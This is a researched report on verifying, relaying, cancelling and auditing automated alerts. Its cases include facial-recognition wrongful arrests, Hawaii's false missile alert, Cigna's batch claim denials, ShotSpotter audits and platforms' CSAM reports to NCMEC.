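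Jacksonville Beach had a written policy that should have prevented Dillon's arrest. It classified facial recognition results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on the agency's own identification. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a line-up met that requirement. This seems right, because the policy didn't specify which evidence would count as independent. Under a legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

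A deputy from another agency, in Lee County, arrested Dillon at home in August 2024 and told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. Each agency could point to another that should have checked the match. The Jacksonville Beach police said that prosecutors alone had decided to issue the warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably throw out anyone who offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause. Pinellas said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely solely on the match.

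### From a fake ID to a jail in Fargo

Even more people handled the Angela Lipps case. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photograph from one fake card through Clearview AI, whose software searches images collected from the internet. The search returned a social media picture of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

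Even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card, and people who use fake cards don't always put their own photograph on them. West Fargo's police chief later described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). His officers gave the name to Fargo's detectives, who were working on similar thefts.

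West Fargo police took no further action against Lipps. In a statement published in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, the department said it had shared the connection at Fargo's request. It had not sent prosecutors any charges against her, because its detectives "did not have enough evidence to charge any person of interest" in their own case.

Fargo's detectives went further, partly because they misunderstood what West Fargo had done. Their then chief, Dave Zibolski, said they "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also run surveillance photographs of the woman in the banks. They also assumed that the card was the one used in a Fargo theft on 9 May, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts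 and driver's licence photograph and treated her as a suspect. Her lawsuit says she has a neck tattoo, unlike the woman in the video.

Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* notes that prosecutors also reviewed the case. Fargo police got their warrant, and on 14 July 2025 U.S. Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, though part of that time was also for unrelated probation violations. Officers then took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges and couldn't pay the $100,000 bail.

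Fargo's detectives didn't interview her until December. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell police that someone was in custody on one of their warrants. But Kramer reported an email showing that six Fargo detectives learned of the arrest in July (*Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*). Her lawyer produced bank records showing her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update (*US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*). Prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest.

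A lead can also sound more certain as people pass it on, as the Kenwood alert did. Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, describe how someone on a mailing list for police and private investigators matched a photograph of a bank fraudster with Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident who later spent six months in jail. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county. Detectives in those two counties could easily have thought that someone who knew Williams had identified her.

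Zibolski issued temporary restrictions on 20 March 2026, and a written policy followed five days later. Under Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers may treat a match only as a lead and may no longer use other police departments' systems. They must record how many leads each search produced. Before a case goes to prosecutors, a supervisor must review it with the investigator and confirm that independent evidence supports the match. The policy also says officers "should" submit all probe images from an incident, which addresses the mistaken assumption about the surveillance photographs.

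The supervisor's review is the most useful change, because it requires someone to ask where the other evidence came from. But the policy also lists reviewing open social media accounts as a way to back up a match. That is an independent check if it means finding a post that shows where the suspect was, but not if it only means looking at more photographs of her face, which Fargo's detective had already done.

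Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. In its answer, the city denies that its detective presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further. It admits that Fargo police had no formal written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training at the time, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case.

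Dismissing the charges didn't clear her of suspicion either. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), one of her lawyers said they had asked the authorities to state that she wasn't involved and hadn't received a reply saying so.

### What the counts leave out

A January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation is the best attempt to find out how often police skip the independent check. Its reporters identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's summary. Forty shared records of cases in which the technology had led to arrests, but 17 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to back up the match. Of the remaining 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

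That is about two thirds of the departments with usable records. The share of their arrests that lacked such evidence may be different, because one arrest may be enough to put a department in the group. Not all of the people arrested were innocent, since a search can find the right person even when nobody checks the match. Departments that shared detailed records may also be more careful than those that didn't, or just better at keeping files.

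Counts of known wrongful arrests are much smaller. The *Post* knew of eight in the United States. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's complaint in the Dillon case raised this to 15 after Richardson's arrest became public. The latest figure, at least 16, comes from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University, quoted in September 2026 in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*. News4JAX attributes a figure of more than two dozen to Dillon's lawyers, which conflicts with the 15 in their complaint.

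The true number is almost certainly higher, because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but her case came to light only in 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque in Kentucky, isn't on the ACLU's April list. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. Someone without such proof might plead guilty or go to prison, and never appear in the count. A defendant who doesn't know that police used the software can't report a false match. Freed Wessler says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

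The counts of wrongful arrests also leave out the searches that worked. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites British government figures linking live facial recognition to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. British forces also run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month. These figures don't show that every match was right. Nobody can work out an error rate without the total number of arrests after a match, since sixteen wrongful arrests out of 100 would be far worse than sixteen out of 100,000.

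Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a live trial, which produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. They published an incorrect-alert rate of 0.0009%, which is the share of all scanned faces that led to a wrong alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about 4%. That is still a good result, but live systems look for people already on a list, so we can infer little from it about how often a retrospective search of a blurry picture finds the right person.

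More than half of the 15 arrests known in June involved a line-up in which the witness picked the wrong person, according to the ACLU. Line-ups are therefore a good place to look for mistakes, but we can't estimate from these cases how often a line-up after a match goes wrong, because the sample leaves out line-ups that identified the right person.

### Evidence that didn't depend on the face

The Eurasia Review article suggests a useful test for any match, which is to set aside the software's suggestion and ask what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the crime. The published accounts of these cases describe very little such evidence. The manager chose Dillon from a line-up built around the match, and the officers compared Choudhury's face with the footage because the software had already done so. Fargo says its investigators also used other methods, but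 those described publicly were mainly further comparisons of Lipps's face.

Under the test, police look for evidence that someone is guilty. They also need to look for evidence that the person is innocent, and such evidence existed in all three cases.

| Person arrested | Independent evidence | What it would have taken to get |
|---|---|---|
| Lipps | Bank records of purchases in Tennessee | An interview, and her consent or a legal request to the bank |
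| Dillon | A plate-reader search that found no trace of his cars | Nothing more, because police already had the result |
| Dillon | The manager's description of the culprit as a regular customer | Nothing more, because she had told the investigator |
| Choudhury | Work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary | A call to his employer or colleagues |

The plate-reader search suggested that Dillon hadn't driven to the county, but didn't prove it. It covered the day of the incident and the days before and after, and found neither of his cars there. He could have come in someone else's car or taken roads without readers. But if the readers would have caught a visiting car four times out of five, finding no trace is five times as likely if the car wasn't there as if it was. The culprit also ate regularly at the place where the incident happened, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.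 Together, these three facts should have stopped the warrant. The complaint says O'Connell left all three out of his application.

The restaurant might have had better evidence, because the man apparently ordered online or through the McDonald's app and so may have left a payment record or phone number. The ACLU alleges that police never asked for these records. Asking the restaurant or the company would probably have taken little of an officer's time, though he might have needed a court order and had to wait for the answer. Unlike Dillon's alibi, the records could also have identified the culprit.

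A face search ignores height, build and tattoos, so comparing these against the footage is a better check than comparing the faces again. Yu and Wessler note that Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Dillon says he told O'Connell that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Looking for it in the footage would have taken minutes, although the picture may have been too poor to show it.

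Police would have to make these checks for guilty suspects too, so preventing one wrongful arrest would take more than one phone call. Suppose each match takes three hours to check, and one match in 50 would otherwise lead to a wrongful arrest. Preventing each wrongful arrest would then take 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of one detective's time. That is still much less than the 163 days Lipps spent in custody, even without counting the guards' and lawyers' time or any damages.

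Checking an alibi can also warn a guilty person, who may run away or destroy evidence. Where that is a risk, police can start with records that don't require contacting the suspect. This risk can't have been the reason for not checking Dillon's alibi, because O'Connell phoned him on the day the match arrived. The case file then shows no activity between mid-January and the end of July 2024, when O'Connell applied for the warrant.

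## Recording, cancelling and auditing alerts

According to the ACLU, the investigator who put Robert Dillon's "93% match" in his notes received no information about how many other faces the search had returned or how poor the photograph was. He could have asked, but people rarely ask about what a message leaves out. It is safer to include this information in the alert and to send anything learned later to everyone who already has the alert.

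### What a relayed alert should carry

Whoever receives an alert needs to know which detector raised it, when, and who passed it on. They need the evidence itself, such as the camera frame or the sound recording, because they can't check a description. They also need to know whether anyone has verified the alert and, if so, what that person compared it with. Finally, they need its current status, since an alert that was open five minutes ago may not be open now.

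Emergency managers already have a format that does most of this. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a standard for public warnings that sensors can also use, gives every message a unique identifier, a sender and a time. A required code marks the message as, for example, actual, an exercise or a test. Another marks it as a new alert, an update, a cancellation or an acknowledgement. Later messages can cite the original's identifier, and the sender can attach images and sound.

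The format also has a certainty rating, but the main part of the message has no field to record whether a person has checked the report. Anyone who used the format for gun or face alerts would have to add one. The invented example below shows why that field matters. In it, software at a railway station compares faces with a wanted list.

| Sender and recipient | Message | What the sender dropped |
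|---|---|---|
| Software to station operator | "Possible match: man at North Station resembles D. Marsh, wanted for burglary." | Nothing yet |
| Operator to city control room | "Match at North Station for D. Marsh, wanted for burglary." | "Possible" |
| Control room to dispatcher | "D. Marsh, wanted for burglary, is at North Station." | That this was a match at all |
| Dispatcher to patrol car | "Burglary suspect identified at North Station." | The name, which an officer could have checked |

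No one in the example lied, but they didn't check anything either. Each person shortened the message a little, and after three relays the officers have good reason to think that someone recognised Marsh.

An alert could have a status field that reads "Unverified: nobody has compared the photographs". The software would copy the status into every relay, and only the verifier could change it, by entering what she compared. The dispatcher could still write "suspect identified", but the officers would see the status next to it. Officers can't see the field over the radio, so the procedure should have the dispatcher read out the status before the name.

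An alert should include how it was checked, because the word "verified" alone would not be enough. SoundThinking, a California company that sells gunshot detection to police, says in *San Francisco's Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology* that officers receive a "verified alert" within about 60 seconds of a shot. That is enough time for someone to listen to a recording, but not to look for a shell casing. The wording "Reviewer heard the recording, nobody has visited the scene" is slightly longer but lets the officer know what to expect.

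The status should also distinguish a false alert from one that is over. The FBI's manual for its NCIC index of warrants and stolen property, available as UCJIS's *Introduction* (2026), has separate messages for cancelling and clearing a record. An agency cancels a record that was invalid, and clears one when, for example, police have caught the wanted person. The index also purges records automatically after a set period. A camera alert could likewise expire after a few minutes and show a notice to call the verifier first. The 13-minute-old alert at Kenwood would then have been marked as expired.

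### Cancelling an alert

Cancelling an alert requires making sure that everyone who might act on it stops, which is harder than sending a second message. A workable procedure has four steps.

1. The verifier cancels the alert under its original number and gives the reason in a few words, such as "umbrella, seen on second camera".
2. The system sends the cancellation to everyone who received the alert. Anyone who passed it on by phone or radio must also pass on the cancellation, so each stage needs a record of whom it told.
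3. The cancellation replaces the original in the same channel. Someone who opens the old link sees "cancelled" across the picture. A separate text message is easy to miss, as the principal's experience at Kenwood showed.
4. The people who could send or stop an armed response confirm that they have read it. The system shows who hasn't, and a named person phones them.

Asking all 15 recipients of an alert to confirm it would probably train them to press the button without reading. Asking only the dispatcher and the few others who can act makes more sense. An automatic receipt from a phone shows only that the message arrived, so it isn't enough.

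The word "cancel" can cause confusion. In an OASIS issue log, the maintainers of the warning standard noted that there are several ways to cancel a message, "each with subtle meanings", and that the basic one is closer to revoking it. For alerts to American mobile phones, the basic cancel takes the message out of service. A contributor to OASIS's *CAP Cancel question* (2019), an email discussion, pointed out that this differs from telling people that all is clear. People who have already read an alert learn nothing new when it stops.

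### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false statewide alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. A person rather than a detector triggered it, but the attempt to withdraw it is unusually well documented.

Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor phoned the officers on the next shift and played a recording that was made to sound like a military message. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later said in a written statement that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live missile alert from a menu, and the software prompted him to confirm. An officer who believed the missile was real had no reason to cancel at that point. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert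 in Hawaii*, a briefing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), noted that the software used the same prompt for tests and live alerts.

The agency knew of the mistake almost at once, because the officer's own phone sounded at 8:08. It told the governor at 8:09 and the police at 8:10. The public did not get a correction by phone, radio and television until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The intervals below come from Wiley's timeline.

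| Time (a.m.) | What the agency did | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:12 | Recognised the mistake and cancelled further transmission | 5 |
| 8:12–8:27 | Phoned counties and broadcasters, and posted on social media at 8:20 | 15 |
| 8:27–8:31 | Chose a type of message for the correction and consulted the federal agency that runs the alert network | 4 |
| 8:31–8:45 | Wrote the correction and sent it | 14 |

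The 8:12 cancellation worked as designed. It stopped any more phones and broadcasters from carrying the alert, but it did not remove the message from screens or send an all-clear. The agency relied on other channels for the next quarter of an hour. Its phone lines were congested, and the governor didn't repeat its Twitter post until 8:24, a delay he attributed to not knowing his password.

Some of the delay came from uncertainty about how to issue a correction. Hawaii's staff phoned the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which owns the federal network, before sending the correction. DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) found that the staff knew they didn't need FEMA's permission but thought it prudent to ask for advice. They waited only four minutes, from their first call at 8:26 until they got through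 at 8:30. Writing the message took more than three times as long, and a template would have saved most of that time.

The FCC's investigators similarly held the agency's lack of preparation "largely responsible" for the delay in their preliminary report, republished in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018). In her testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that the drill checklist had no step for correcting a false alert, and that corrections should go out over the same systems as the false alert.

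McGinnis thought a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. She is probably right, because the other officers in the room had understood that it was a drill. They had heard only the same recording, but each had judged it independently. The broadcasters and phone companies that relayed the alert could not have stopped it, because they have no discretion to question alerts sent over the network.

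After its false missile alert, Hawaii began requiring two people to activate any alert or test. It also prepared a correction template and set up a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The same page says a North Korean missile would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so the correction came well after a real missile would have arrived.

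Other places could not cancel an alert at all. Monterey Park, California, sent a live message instead of a test, using software that had no cancel function. At the time, FEMA only recommended that vendors include one, but after the inspector general's review it agreed to require one. Buyers should ask to see a cancellation arrive on a recipient's phone before they sign a contract for an alert system.

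### Measuring whether anyone checks

Good records also let an auditor find out whether the verifier is really checking the alerts. The easiest measure is the time she spends on each one, and the best-known example of what it can reveal comes from health insurance.

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, used a program called PxDx to find claims for tests or treatments that the company didn't consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Its doctors then signed off the denials in batches, as Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) explains. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from company documents, that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could deny a claim without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's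 *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, said "We literally click and submit" and added that 50 claims took ten seconds.

Going through 300,000 claims takes about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each. The difference is far too large for fast reading to explain.

Cigna replied that it had created the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings. It has also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Both points may be true, but patients may still be left with the bill. If a simple mismatch of codes doesn't need a doctor, the doctor's signature only gives the impression that a doctor reviewed the claim.

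A congressional committee questioned Cigna about the system that spring. The Hospitalist reported that two members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an account by Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, of dashboards that tracked how fast doctors worked. In the version republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, the dashboards listed four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Day recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases properly in that time.

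An employer can use review times as evidence or as targets, as Cigna's two figures show. An average of 1.2 seconds proves that nobody read the file. A four-minute target pushes doctors to stop reading. The circuit-board experiment suggested that a long review proves little about how careful it was. An auditor should look for reviews too short to be real, but avoid rewarding reviewers for being fast or slow.

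The share of alerts that the verifier rejects is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many are false. In the earlier example with 10 real alerts in 1,000, a good reviewer rejected about 94%. If she had rejected only 20%, she would have passed at least 790 of the 990 false ones, and something would clearly be wrong. But a reviewer who rejected everything without looking would be right 99% of the time and would miss every gun. Comparing reviewers who receive the same mix of alerts is more useful than looking for an ideal rate.

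An auditor can also start with the actions, taking 50 stops or arrests that followed an alert and looking for a record of the check behind each one. To count, the record should name the verifier, show what they compared, and have been entered before the action. A missing record is itself a finding, as it was for the police departments whose facial recognition files didn't show whether anyone had looked for other evidence.

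### Planting test alerts

To find out how often the verifier is right, which none of these measures shows, somebody has to test her with alerts whose correct answers are already known. Airports have done this for decades.

In threat image projection, the software in an X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine shows that the item was a test. If she lets the bag through, it shows that she missed one. When she raises an alarm and the software has added nothing, she treats the threat as possibly real and the bag is searched. The machine logs each result, so managers can see what share of the planted threats each screener catches.

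Planted threats may also help screeners find real ones. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Real bombs are much rarer than that, and planted ones give screeners more targets to find.

One week's scores aren't enough to judge a verifier. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, who studied these scores in 2005, recommended combining a lot of data before judging an individual, and using a large and varied library of images. A verifier who gets all of 20 planted alerts right could still have a true error rate of 14%, because someone with that rate would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, a verifier who gets 60 in a row right could still have an error rate of about 5%.

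An alert reviewer would need a different mix of planted tests from a baggage screener. Most should be false alerts, triggered by objects such as umbrellas and toy guns, because stopping false alerts is most of her job. A few should show real weapons, to reveal whether she has started to reject everything. All the planted alerts should look like ordinary ones and arrive at the same times of day, or she will learn to spot them.

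A planted gun alert could also do serious harm if people mistook it for a real one. The software should tell the verifier that the alert was a test as soon as she decides, and block it from going further. It can't block a phone call, so she should make any call to the police on a line that the test system controls, or with a supervisor beside her who knows about the test. Tests and live alerts should not share a login and menu, as they did in Hawaii's software.

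The safety office at Kenwood got the answer right, so testing the verifier alone would not have found the fault there. The organisation should also test its cancellations. For example, it could send a clearly marked exercise alert to every recipient, cancel it two minutes later, and ask each of them after ten minutes whether the alert is still open. Dispatchers should know about the exercise beforehand. A yes from any recipient indicates a problem with the cancellation.

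### Audits of gunshot detection

Gunshot detection has had more outside audits than most alert systems, and they show how hard it is to measure false alarms when no one knows for certain which sounds were gunfire. SoundThinking's system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on buildings and street poles to locate loud bangs. Software classifies each sound, and the company's staff review it before an alert goes to the police. SoundThinking (2026) counted 200,876 published alerts in 2025.

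In *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts that police responded to in 2020 and early 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. But 8,346 of the alerts had no recorded outcome. Excluding them raises the share to 10.9%, and without those outcomes nobody can tell which figure is more accurate. The city has since stopped using ShotSpotter, and in August 2026 it was revising its plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

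The Chicago report calls all 50,176 alerts "confirmed", meaning that they had passed the company's review. In New York, "confirmed" means that police found evidence of a shooting. By that standard, only 8% to 20% of alerts were confirmed in the months the New York City Comptroller sampled in 2022 and 2023. Because the definitions differ, someone comparing the two cities could wrongly conclude that Chicago's system made no errors.

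The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that ShotSpotter met its contract's performance targets most of the time, but that those targets counted only the shootings it missed, not the alerts where officers found nothing. A vendor judged only on missed shootings has an incentive to send alerts for sounds that may not be gunfire.

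SoundThinking objected that the audit focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. Defenders of such systems usually argue that missing evidence doesn't prove a false alarm, and the police argued much the same. In a reply printed by the New York City Comptroller (2024), the department said it was limited in what it could call a confirmed shooting when officers found no casings, video or witnesses. It said it was open to the auditors' recommendations for a better standard but had received none.

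The objection is partly right, because officers can miss evidence of a real shooting. A revolver leaves no casings, people pick casings up, and officers search in the dark. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 (5%) to be unfounded, and left the other 771 unconfirmed. CBS News reported "false alarms 87% of the time", which counted the unconfirmed alerts as false. Changing "possible match" to "suspect identified" is a similar error.

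The same numbers don't support the company either. Taken at face value, they mean that between 13% and 95% of that month's alerts were real shootings. That range is too wide for an officer to know what to expect or for a city to decide whether to renew the contract. SoundThinking says only 15% of San Francisco's gunfire incidents in 2019 led to an emergency call, and presents the rest as shootings that police would otherwise have missed. If that count of incidents comes from the alerts, the company is assuming that the alerts were right.

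A city could narrow the range by setting off fireworks at recorded times and places and counting how many the system reports as gunfire. It could also pick 100 alerts at random and search those scenes thoroughly, in daylight and with nearby camera footage. A rise in the confirmed share from 13% to 40% would support the company's position, while little change would support the auditors'.

Newer audits mostly assess whether alerts are useful rather than whether they are true. An alert about a real shooting may lead to no arrest because the gunman has gone. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that the system sped up police responses, but arrests did not surge and gun-related incidents did not fall significantly, as Burdelski (2025) reported in *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds*.

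*Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) reports on 5,853 alerts in Detroit between 2018 and 2022. Two led to an arrest and 798, or about 14%, to the recovery of a gun. The study was still under peer review. Detroit's police chief says the system helps officers solve shootings, and has been quoted as crediting it with two different figures for arrests in 2025, 78 and 256. Better policing is unlikely to explain the gap between two arrests in almost five years and at least 78 in one. The researchers and the police may be counting different things, perhaps arrests at the scene and arrests after an investigation. Settling this would require a record of each alert's outcome and a rule for what counts as an outcome.

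According to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* (2026), Denver's police respond to an alert that the company has reviewed only if the system detected at least three shots, someone also called 911, or the alert came from a known hotspot. Three bangs are less likely than one to be a car backfiring, and gunfire is more common in a hotspot, but only the 911 call is evidence that didn't come from the microphones. Denver's system produced more than 25,000 alerts and 655 arrests between 2020 and June 2026, or about one arrest for every 38 alerts.

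## Alerts from online platforms and AI companies

When software flags a private chat or a file in someone's cloud storage, only the company's staff can check it at first. There are no outside witnesses, whereas Denver's police can ask for a 911 call to support a gunshot alert because other people may have heard the shots. In the United States, the police may need a warrant to look at the flagged chat or file at all.

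### From a flagged file to a detective

Platforms look for child sexual abuse material partly by comparing files with a list of known images. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file's contents and looks for the same code on the list. Changing one pixel completely changes an ordinary cryptographic hash, so a match means the two files are almost certainly identical. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses a looser hash that still matches after someone resizes the picture.

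Hashes can't find new images, so platforms also use classifiers, programs that score how much a picture looks like abuse. Somebody has normally looked at an image before adding it to a hash list, but when a classifier flags a picture, the user may be the only person who has seen it.

In the United States, the alert then goes through these stages:

1. An employee of the platform may open the file, or the platform may report it automatically.
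2. The platform sends a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house. Federal law requires platforms to report apparent abuse material they know about, but not to search for it.
3. NCMEC adds what it can, such as a likely location based on the user's internet address, and forwards the report to the police. In the United States this is usually one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces.
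4. An investigator decides whether to seek the user's name, apply for a search warrant or drop the case.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one picture, so this total is not a count of suspects.

Platforms often close a user's account without waiting for the police to investigate. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures when his phone backed them up. Google closed his account and reported him. According to Kashmir Hill's 2022 article in *The New York Times*, the police investigator concluded that there had been no crime, but struggled to tell the father because the closed account had included his email and phone service. The police had no power to reverse the closure, and Google wouldn't restore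 the account even after the father sent it the police report.

### Whether anyone opened the file

NCMEC's reporting form asks whether the platform viewed the file. The answer can determine what the police may do next.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, police can repeat the search without a warrant as long as they go no further than the company did. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a parcel that courier staff had opened and found to contain white powder. In 2016 a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government for this purpose, so its staff are also limited in what they can open without a warrant.

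Police can normally open a file without a warrant if a platform employee has already opened it. Appeals courts disagree about whether they can do so when only software has examined the file.

| Case | Court | Could police open the file without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas | Yes, because opening it only confirmed what the hash match had shown |
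| *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky | Yes, because the match made the contents virtually certain |
| *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit, which covers California | No, because no Google employee had viewed the files and the agent learned more by opening them |
| *United States v. Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit, which covers New York | No, but prosecutors could use the evidence because police had acted in good faith |

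Courts disagree mainly about how much police already know from a match. In *Miller*, the defendant had not challenged the reliability of hashing, and the court saw little left for the detective to discover. In *Wilson*, Google reported four email attachments under a general category of abuse image. The agent opened them and described what they showed in an application for a search warrant. Google's staff had previously viewed matching images, but not Wilson's own files. The court ruled against the search, which a California state court had upheld a year earlier.

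Opening the file is the obvious way to verify the alert, and it could spare an innocent person a search of his home. But if the alert is wrong, the officer has looked at a private picture without permission. The argument from certainty is much weaker for a classifier than for a hash, because a classifier only estimates what a new picture shows. The San Francisco father's photographs were new, so they could not match any known abuse image.

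Getting a warrant takes time, but the requirement need not stop the police from pursuing a case, because the court in *Maher* suggested that a hash match alone might be enough to get one. The judge's review also adds a stage of verification, although the judge may have little evidence beyond the match.

A platform employee can avoid all this by opening the file before reporting it. But the form doesn't record how long the employee viewed the file, so a one-second glance has the same legal effect as a careful review.

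NCMEC counted 61.8 million images, videos and other files in platforms' reports for 2025. At ten seconds each, reviewing them all would take about 172,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 86 people. That seems affordable for companies of this size. However, 26.3 million of the files were videos, which take longer to review, and looking at such material all day can harm reviewers.

### Reports that police cannot use

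In 2024 Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford published a study of the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system, based on interviews with platforms, police and NCMEC staff. They found that investigators struggled to tell which reports to handle first. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect or didn't say whether anyone had viewed the file. Some concerned memes shared as jokes or out of outrage. A report that would have led police to a child who was still being abused could appear to contain as little information as one that would not.

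NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 21.3 million reports for 2025, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Part of the drop comes from a change that lets platforms combine related incidents into one report, so the lower count doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

The quality of reports is also a problem. Amazon's AI division sent more than a million reports in 2025, about one in twenty of the total. None named a suspect or a location, according to The Washington Times (2026), and NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable". Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon found the material while scanning data for training its AI models. That would explain the missing suspects, because Amazon would not know who uploaded a picture it copied from the public web. The reports may still have identified the pictures correctly.

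Police have also complained about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In February 2026 *The Guardian* reported that task force officers considered many tips from Meta's automated moderation "junk" that took time away from other cases.

Platforms have an incentive to report too much. A large platform that knowingly fails to report can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars, while most of the work created by a useless report falls to the detective. Since detectives can't easily shift that burden back to the platform, NCMEC could publish the share of each company's reports that police were able to use.

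Better detectors would also help. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier, developed with NCMEC, that scores each image to guide human reviewers. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026). A flagged image was therefore about 1.9 times as likely to be abusive (1 / 0.52). But the share of flagged images that were abusive could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 87%, and a reviewer would need to know which.

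### The alert that OpenAI did not pass on

With conversations about violence, a company can also make the opposite mistake of reviewing an alert and not reporting it. Reporting these conversations is usually voluntary. US law on stored communications allows a provider to tell the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to.

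OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles such conversations in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, act on a breach of the rules or escalate it. OpenAI investigates a smaller group of cases in more depth, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

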